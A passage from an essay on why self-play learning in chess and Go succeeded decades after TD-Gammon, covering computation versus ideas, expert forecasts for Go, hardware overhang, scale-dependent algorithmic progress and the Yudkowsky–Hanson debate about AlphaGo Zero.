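| Giraffe | TD learning, self-play, shallow network | learned through alpha-beta search, positions from computer games | about international master |
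| Stockfish 14 and later | shallow network | fast updates, alpha-beta search, data from Leela | wins most engine tournaments |
| Stormphrax | self-play from random weights, shallow network | fast updates, modern alpha-beta search | far above human level |
| NeuroGo | TD learning, self-play | Go knowledge in the network | weak amateur |
| RLGO without relearning | TD learning, self-play | a million pattern features, fast alpha-beta search | weak amateur |
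| Descent | self-play, value function without a policy | deep network, learned from the whole search tree | beat strong AlphaZero-style networks at Othello |

All the successful self-taught players in this table used search during training or trained on games generated by search, so none of them was just TD-Gammon's method run on faster hardware.

### The diagnoses of the 1990s

Tesauro attributed TD-Gammon's success mainly to the dice. The later programs suggest that a learner needs a wide range of positions, and that dice are only one way to supply them. KnightCap got its variety from its opponents and Giraffe from its starting positions. Meep used a small book of openings and then always played its top-rated move, but its search trees were full of positions that neither side would have chosen. RLGO made one move in ten at random, and eight training runs ended within about 100 points of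 one another. All eight remained weak, so a lack of dice was probably not the cause.

Lai argued that a network's input encoding should be smooth, meaning that positions with similar inputs should have similar values. He warned against the common encoding with 768 yes-or-no inputs, one for each kind of piece on each square. In that encoding, moving a bishop to the next square changes the inputs as much as moving it across the board, so the network can't easily tell that the first change is smaller. Stormphrax uses these 768 inputs, in eight versions, and plays far better than Giraffe did, so an encoding that isn't smooth may slow learning but not prevent it.

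Search also removes some of the roughness, because most chess programs keep searching until the captures are over before they evaluate a position. RLGO had no equivalent for Go.

Tesauro's guess about simple linear concepts was wrong for chess, at least for a program that searches. KnightCap had a rating of 1650 when its evaluation used only the values of the pieces. His guess seems to have been right for Go. RLGO played poorly however long it trained when it used only features for single points, which made its evaluation a linear function of the raw board.

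Meep and Giraffe both learned from their own estimates and reached master level, so Thrun's fear that errors would build up as each value copied a later one has not held up as a general objection. Lai thought learning from estimates was an advantage. If a player makes 39 good moves and loses because of one blunder, learning from the final result penalizes all 40 moves, whereas TD learning mostly penalizes those near the blunder. RLGO also performed much worse when it learned from the final result alone (λ = 1) than when it used smaller values of λ.

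AlphaGo Zero nevertheless learned its values from final results, and the amount of data probably explains why this worked. A single result is a very noisy measure of a position, and it takes about 2,500 results to estimate an even chance to within one percentage point. A program can average out this noise over millions of games but not over a few thousand. Tesauro's preference for λ = 0.7 may well have been correct for the amount of data he had.

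The remaining factor is training time, which Thrun named first. Meep reached master-level chess after 1,000 games and Giraffe after three days, so that level did not need enormous training, though going far beyond it took much more. In Go, RLGO's ordinary value function was still weak after a million games and was improving only slowly by the end. Longer training helps only if the value function can represent better evaluations than it has already learned.

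### Computation or ideas?

The best-known case for computation is the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton, who set out TD learning in 1988 and was one of the researchers behind RLGO. Sutton argues that general methods that can use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, win in the long run over methods built on human knowledge. He cites both chess and Go as examples. He sees self-play as important because it lets a program use computation to generate experience.

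Seen this way, the 1990s researchers had the right idea too early. Stormphrax is good evidence for this, since its shallow network started from random weights, learned from its own games, and now plays at a superhuman level. The newer methods also continue the older ones. Plaat finds bootstrapping, or improving estimates with other estimates, at the basis of both reinforcement learning and minimax, and three times in AlphaZero. Similarly, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington wrote in a forum post, *TD learning by self play (TD-Gammon)*, that he could see no conceptual difference between TD-Gammon's learning and AlphaZero's except in how each program obtains its target values.

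That exception matters a great deal. Meep's learning rules differed mainly in their targets, and the best beat TDLeaf by almost 1,100 points with the same time per game. The redesigned Go network of 1994 needed about 220 times fewer games than the plain one. More computation can't explain either result. Sutton's essay doesn't claim otherwise, since it recommends methods that keep improving with scale and doesn't say that every early method did. With only 2 × 2 patterns as features, for example, RLGO stopped improving after about 2,000 games, and another 998,000 made little difference.

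The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took nearly the opposite view in his 2018 paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that DeepMind had overstated its claim to have started from a blank slate. People had built in the tree search and chosen a convolutional network that suited the board, and the programs learned neither from data. Marcus wanted AI researchers to pay more attention to such built-in structure.

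The record supports his view that structure is important. RLGO learned very slowly when similar patterns shared no weights, and fastest when they shared weights across the whole board. Every trained version of Meep searched during training, but only those that learned from the whole search tree became strong. Without its search, AlphaGo Zero would have had no better moves to imitate.

But much of this structure was not new. Samuel's checkers program learned from its own search in 1959, Schraudolph and colleagues had used convolution by 1994, and Tesauro and Galperin proposed training a network on rollouts in 1996. If the ideas alone had been enough, Go programs should have improved much earlier. No particular version of the structure is indispensable, either. AlphaZero stopped using the symmetries of the Go board without obvious harm, and Descent replaced both MCTS and the policy network.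 Marcus was arguing about how much should be built into a program, not whether its designers had thought of something new.

A third possibility is that some ideas help only above a certain scale, so that "better ideas" and "more computation" are not separate explanations. RLGO, for example, learned much more slowly with 3 × 3 patterns than with 2 × 2 patterns, and the larger patterns gave better results only after about 100,000 games. A researcher limited to 10,000 games would have chosen the 2 × 2 patterns, even after measuring both carefully.

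The same thing may have happened with other parts of the method. Learning from final game results is too noisy in a short training run but works in a long one. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reported that shortcut connections made almost no difference to a network of 18 layers and a large difference to one of 34. A search of only a few simulations can even teach a network to avoid the best move. Someone who tried any of these techniques on a workstation in 1995 could reasonably have given it up.

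The difficulty with this view is that almost any failure can be blamed on too little computation unless someone measures the scale at which an idea begins to work. That scale also depends on the algorithm, and some of the apparent need for more computation was really a need for a better algorithm. Danihelka and colleagues made AlphaZero-style learning work with two simulations per move. Expert Iteration succeeded at Hex with about a hundred-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's computation, and Descent succeeded with a quarter of a graphics processor.

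Still, the third view fits Go best and only partly fits chess. To reach master level in chess, the older methods mostly needed a better way to learn from search, and a 1990s laboratory probably had enough computing power for one. No method that needs so little computation is known for Go on the full board. Self-play training took too much computation for a network large enough to judge whole groups, and smaller networks could not make use of the extra games.

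Researchers could still test the two explanations in Go by training AlphaGo Zero's deep network with ordinary TD learning, using its full computing budget but only one-ply play and no tree search. If the program became superhuman, Tesauro's method was only underpowered. Existing results are only suggestive. Self-play without search strengthened the original AlphaGo's policy network, but that network had already learned from human experts, and in Hex the same approach fell behind Expert Iteration.

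## What does the case teach about forecasting AI progress?

People who forecast progress in computer Go had to judge whether it depended more on computation or on ideas before anyone could run the experiments that could settle the question. Some published dates along with their reasons, and a forecast can have the right date but the wrong reasons, or the reverse.

### Forecasts for Go, 1997 to 2015

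In July 1997, two months after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, The New York Times published George Johnson's *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*. In it, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of Go, said it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at the game. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than 19 years later.

Hut had good reasons for pessimism. Johnson wrote that a Go program as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to look as far ahead as a chess program, and would still have no simple way to judge the positions it reached. David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search worthless and said a program had to "play smart like a person". He had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, which narrowed some 200 possible moves to 5 or 10. AlphaGo's policy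 network later did much the same job, so Fotland was right about what a Go program needed. But nobody Johnson quoted suggested a program could learn the patterns by itself. Hut's estimate of a century was not absurd if programmers had to write down everything an expert knows.

Ten years later, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, was far more optimistic. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he forecast that brute force could produce a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years.

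Hsu argued that a 12-ply search in Go need not be larger than Deep Blue's in chess. Alpha-beta search reduces the effective number of moves per turn to about its square root. Null-move pruning, which drops a line if one side would still be winning after skipping a turn, reduces it to about the fourth root. For Go's roughly 250 moves per turn, that is about 4. Judging the positions at the end of the search was harder, because the program had to work out which groups of stones would survive. Hsu thought this might take up to a million further positions for each one judged, provided the program stored and reused its results. He therefore wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from better chips, another 100 from combining 480 of them, and another 100 from a decade of hardware progress.

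Hsu was right about the date, with more than a year to spare, but wrong about the method. His machine would have examined over 100 trillion positions per second, while AlphaGo Zero examined about 4,000 per second in its training games and evaluated each one with a large neural network. He had also doubted that Monte Carlo methods would contribute much.

By 2014, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. Rémi Coulom, who had introduced MCTS, disliked making predictions but guessed that a program would need about ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap. AlphaGo did so two years later. Also in 2014, Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who had worked on the program Fuego, wrote *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* for IEEE Spectrum. Schaeffer had once thought that no computer would beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime, but now found it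 plausible that one soon would. The three expected MCTS to succeed with random games and "a dash of knowledge", and recommended not evaluating positions at all. They also considered programs that learn a new game from its rules, including by self-play, but wrote that no such approach had truly succeeded.

AlphaGo did use MCTS, but its value network brought evaluation back. AlphaGo Zero then dropped the rollouts and relied on self-play.

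| Forecast | Time expected | Time taken | Method expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | 100 years or more | 19 years | none given |
| Hsu, 2007 | within 10 years | 8 years | brute force on special chips (wrong) |
| Coulom, 2014 | about 10 years | 2 years | none given |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014 | no date, possibly soon | 2 years | MCTS with random games and some knowledge (half right) |

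Deep learning entered the public discussion late. In December 2015, the American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015) quoted a *Wired* report that deep learning suited Go because it handles spatial patterns well. A Go programmer commenting on Facebook's program in SmartGo's *facebook go* was more doubtful. Evaluating one position with a network took as long as about 3,000 random playouts, and the programmer argued that pattern recognition suits shallow problems, whereas Go is deep and needs lookahead.

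AlphaGo combined the two, and by December it had already beaten a professional, Fan Hui. Google Research's *AlphaGo* dates the match to 5–9 October 2015 and says it took place behind closed doors. For more than three months, outsiders were forecasting something that had already happened. Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* reports that when DeepMind announced the result, it said earlier estimates had put this level of play 5 to 10 years further off.

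Hut and Coulom both overestimated, by a factor of about five, how long it would take a computer to beat the best Go players. Correcting all expert forecasts by that factor would be a mistake, because some experts err in the other direction. Hsu recalls that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

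Another way to forecast is to ignore the experts and extend a line through past ratings. This would have worked well for chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, and the jump it singles out, in 2008, was worth four years. Go has almost no early ratings to draw a line through. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports Fotland's warning that the older data are poor, because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

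In 2016, the policy researcher Miles Brundage examined whether AlphaGo had broken the trend after accounting for its hardware and its developers' effort. Constantin's *performance trends in ai* (2017) reproduces a graph of AlphaGo's rating against its hardware and concludes that exponential growth in hardware produced linear or slower growth in Elo. Faster improvement would have required better algorithms as well as more hardware.

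The published ratings give a rough estimate of how much extra hardware during play contributed to AlphaGo's lead. AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on one machine with 8 graphics processors and about 3,144 on many machines with 176, so 22 times as many processors added about 250 points, or 57 per doubling. The best rival, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929, which is 961 points below the single-machine version. At 57 points per doubling, closing that gap would have taken 17 doublings, or more than 100,000 times as much hardware. The extra processors account for only about a fifth of the many-machine version's lead over Crazy Stone.

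The remaining factors are training and effort. Crazy Stone was mainly one man's work and had no deep network to train, while the first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. A trend line through earlier Go programs showed what small teams could do without deep networks. A large company's entry changed what the line measured, and fitting the line more carefully would not have revealed that change.

### Small boards and large ones

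The 1990s programs failed with little computing power, and how much that should have counted against self-play depends on what else researchers knew. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new method in ten will eventually work at a large scale, and that 80% of the methods that will work fail at a small scale, compared with 95% of those that won't. A small-scale failure then lowers the chance of later success only slightly, from 10% to 8.6%. Now suppose researchers test a method at several scales, and that 60% of the methods that will eventually work improve steadily, compared with 10% of the others. Steady improvement would raise the chance from 10% to 40%.

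Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made this kind of measurement with AlphaZero's method and the game of Hex, which works on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying their width, depth and training time, and recorded the best rating reached for each amount of computation. If perfect play has a rating of 0, the results between random and perfect play roughly follow

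```
rating = 510 × log₁₀(operations) − 430 × (board width) − 4,400
```

Ten times as much computation adds about 500 points. Each extra row and column subtracts 430 points, which take about seven times as much computation to regain. By this formula, perfect play needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations on the 3 × 3 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on the 9 × 9 board. There were no sudden jumps, and Jones found that curves fitted only to the smaller boards predicted the larger ones well. The error shrank quickly as the fit included more sizes.

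With the same compute budget, a method can appear to work or fail depending on the size of the board. With 7 × 10¹² operations, the program plays perfectly on the 5 × 5 board. On the 9 × 9 board, it would be about 1,720 Elo points below a perfect player and would win perhaps one game in 20,000 against it. A researcher who tried only the larger board would reasonably conclude that the method didn't work.

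Computers in 1995 were good enough to produce the lower end of such a curve. Thrun's 20 workstations could do about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations in two weeks, and one successful run on every board from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 takes about 4 × 10¹⁴. Finding the best network for each size would have taken many more runs, but a patient group could have done it for the smallest boards.

There was no AlphaZero to test, however, and a curve predicts only the performance of the method that produced it. TD learning with a one-ply search would have given its own curve, which might well have flattened, as RLGO's did when it had only small patterns as features. So the experiment would have helped to show whether the existing method deserved a larger budget, but not how well a method nobody had invented would perform. Jones also warns that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex, with its simple rules.

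Small experiments have misled even language-model researchers who set out to draw such curves. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a recent survey of the field that found many published curves hard to reproduce, and those built from small models unreliable. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight ways of refining a language model after its initial training, using models of four sizes, and found that the ranking changed with size. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters and all came from one family, so the result may not hold for the models companies sell. Still, testing only the small models would have misled a researcher, just as RLGO's pattern features would have misled anyone limited to 10,000 games.

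### New programs on old computers

Computers can also be fast enough for a task before anyone has a program that can do it. People who study AI forecasting call this a "hardware overhang."

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post, measures this for chess using Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network. It matched the program against a copy with half as much thinking time, repeated this with less and less time for both, and added up the differences.

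| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2860, a level Stockfish reaches by searching roughly 90,000 positions per move. The post concludes that an ordinary 1997 PC could have played at his level, about nine years before PC programs of the time did. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second. In 22.5 seconds, the average time per move behind these ratings, it would have searched about 50,000 times as many positions as Stockfish needs to match Kasparov.

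The date is uncertain by a few years. In an earlier version of the test, from 2020, a 1994 processor was enough to reach Kasparov's level, but that version did not measure Stockfish's speed directly. The newer figures might also support an earlier date, since they imply that a 1995 Pentium could examine 6,200 positions per second, or 140,000 in 22.5 seconds. The ratings come from games between programs, so they may not match the human scale exactly.

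A larger reservation is that a 1997 programmer could have run Stockfish but probably could not have developed it, because its developers test each change by having the engine play thousands of fast games on modern machines.

Neural engines scale down to old hardware less well than conventional ones. In the 2020 test, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on old hardware. A slower computer can run a conventional program by examining fewer positions, each of which takes very little computation. A deep network needs a large, fixed amount of computation for each position. One of AlphaZero's size takes about 3 billion operations per chess position, so a PC doing 100 million operations per second would need half a minute for each. Small networks like the one Stockfish now uses avoid most of this computation. Large networks also fit badly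 into an old PC's memory.

Even so, a home computer could have played Go at close to a professional's level in 1997 if it had been given the weights of AlphaGo Zero's larger network. Without search, the network nearly matched the program that beat Fan Hui. It needs about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ operations per move, which would take that PC five and a half minutes, plus the time to read the weights from disk. Nobody could have produced the weights then, because training would have taken the fastest supercomputer of the day thousands of years.

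A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of the hardware needed to run a program and the hardware needed to find it. For chess with conventional search, hardware that could run a strong program existed long before the program did. For Go, the hardware for training arrived last, so it determined when strong programs appeared.

### How much an algorithm is worth depends on scale

If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation, forecasters of AI progress often count it as a tenfold gain for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on language models. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

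One study removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more computation the models needed. All the tested changes, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, accounted for a 7.9-fold difference in computation. Adding estimates from other work for untested changes still left the total below 100-fold.

They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extended to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gains look like this:

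| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the whole decade of algorithmic progress would yield perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than hardware gave over a similar period.

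Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had under 30 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation and is sensitive to the fitted slope for LSTMs. They also say that better settings might narrow the gap, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. But an independent experiment supports their finding. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested improvements on small language models of two sizes. Some helped at both sizes, with a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Others, which had been classed in advance as needing large computers, made the smaller models worse, and this disadvantage disappeared only as the models grew.

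*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the distinction in a form that suits forecasting. Suppose capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. An ordinary improvement lifts the whole line, while a scale-dependent one makes it steeper. Take an old method with

```
capability = log₁₀(operations)
```

and a new one with

```
capability = 1.1 × log₁₀(operations) − 1.5
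```

The scores in this example are invented, but the amounts of computation are realistic. At 10¹³ operations, roughly what TD-Gammon 1.0 used, the new method scores 12.8 and the old one 13.0. The two are equal at 10¹⁵, and above that the new method is better. At 10²², near AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, it scores 22.7 against 22.0, and the old method would need five times as much computation to match it. A 1990s laboratory would have chosen the old method even if it had measured both correctly, because it could only compare them at small scales.

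Because of this, no single number can measure how much Go algorithms improved between 1994 and 2017. The answer depends on the budget and the starting point used for the comparison. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

If the best ideas show their value only on large machines, limits on computing power would slow their discovery as well as their use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests instead that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected ever more computation, and would have found different ones if the amount had been fixed. Go gives this view some support. DeepMind designed a method that used its thousands of chips, while David Wu found ways to manage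 with fewer than 30. But Wu was improving a design that DeepMind had already shown to work, which is easier than finding one with little computation.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero revived an older argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought an AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event both men call "foom". Hanson expected slower progress, spread across many companies and built from a large stock of specialized knowledge and components.

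Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. He argued that it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had built it from a simple design, without a market of specialized suppliers. In two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than any of them, without any program rewriting itself. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that humans had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

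Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools with superhuman ability at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real problems, he argued, still needed complicated combinations of tools, in which the design of any single part mattered less. The dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the whole economy across a wide range of tasks, and he thought a Go program provided little evidence about that. The complexity of the strongest broad systems, including the human brain, would be better evidence.

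Some readers thought he gave the program too little weight. Earlier Go programs had been complicated combinations of methods, and the new one replaced them with a single method. Similar networks had already taken over image recognition and Atari games, so this was perhaps the third or fourth case of its kind.

Yudkowsky was right that human knowledge was unnecessary in Go, although Wu later found that some of it saved KataGo about a third of its training. His argument from speed is weaker. The program used the four TPUs he mentions to play, not to train. Training took only three days because DeepMind could use hundreds of millions of times as much computation as TD-Gammon's training had. DeepMind's lead was also brief, since within two years Facebook had reproduced the result and Wu had greatly reduced the computation it required.

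Later systems are stronger evidence against Hanson's position. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a plain transformer with a lot of computation beat many specialized programs. These models are much broader than a Go program, which is the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for. But they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Their simple design was enough to absorb accumulated human knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero did without it.

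### What board games leave out

In 1995, Tesauro described complex board games as a good testing ground because the measure of success is clear and a computer can easily simulate the board, the rules and the outcome. The same features limit what we can learn from the games. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) points out that Go is deterministic, both players see everything, nothing changes while a player thinks, and the game is easy to simulate and score. It argues that the only hard thing about Go is its huge number of possible moves.

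AlphaGo Zero depended on these conditions at every step. Its shorter run involved about 1.6 × 10¹² simulated moves, which would have taken about 50,000 years if a physical robot had needed one second for each. The exact rules let the search look ahead without accumulating prediction errors, and the final score gave every game an undisputed label. The Hex curves and the Stockfish test also come from settings with these conditions, so they are weak grounds for expecting equally smooth or fast progress in areas such as household robotics.

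The lesson also applies outside games, wherever a machine can check results with little computation, and that includes some very difficult work. Mathematics is the clearest example, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof checker gives a mathematical program a way to judge its results, as the rules and the final score did for AlphaGo Zero. But it does not supply an opponent of equal strength, so someone or something still has to choose problems of suitable difficulty.

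No comparable checker exists for open-ended work such as planning a company's strategy. A forecaster could therefore ask of any task how hard it is to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The jump from amateur to superhuman Go is a relevant precedent for tasks that a computer can check in a fraction of a second, but a much poorer one for tasks where the result takes a year to appear or experts disagree about it.

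### The failures nobody rereads

People reread TD-Gammon and the 1994 Go network because something similar later succeeded, so the two are a biased sample. A reader who knows only such cases will conclude that early failure means little and that more computation usually helps, but that reader never hears about the methods that kept failing.

Hsu's proposed brute-force Go machine is one of the few failed approaches that left a clear record. In 2007, his proposal and self-play learning looked similar to outsiders. Neither had produced a strong Go program, and supporters of each could say that it needed far more computing power. Hsu's case was in some ways stronger, because he had calculated how much he needed and where it would come from. The same approach had also beaten the world chess champion, but no brute-force machine ever became a Go champion.

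Measuring how often "it only needs more computation" is true would require collecting every method whose supporters said so at the time, then counting how many succeeded. Even that count would be difficult, because many methods were never retried with more computation. Thrun reported that NeuroChess was improving steeply when he stopped. Apparently nobody has since trained a chess program with his second network, which predicted how a position would change, using anything close to modern amounts of computation, so we don't know whether the idea would work.
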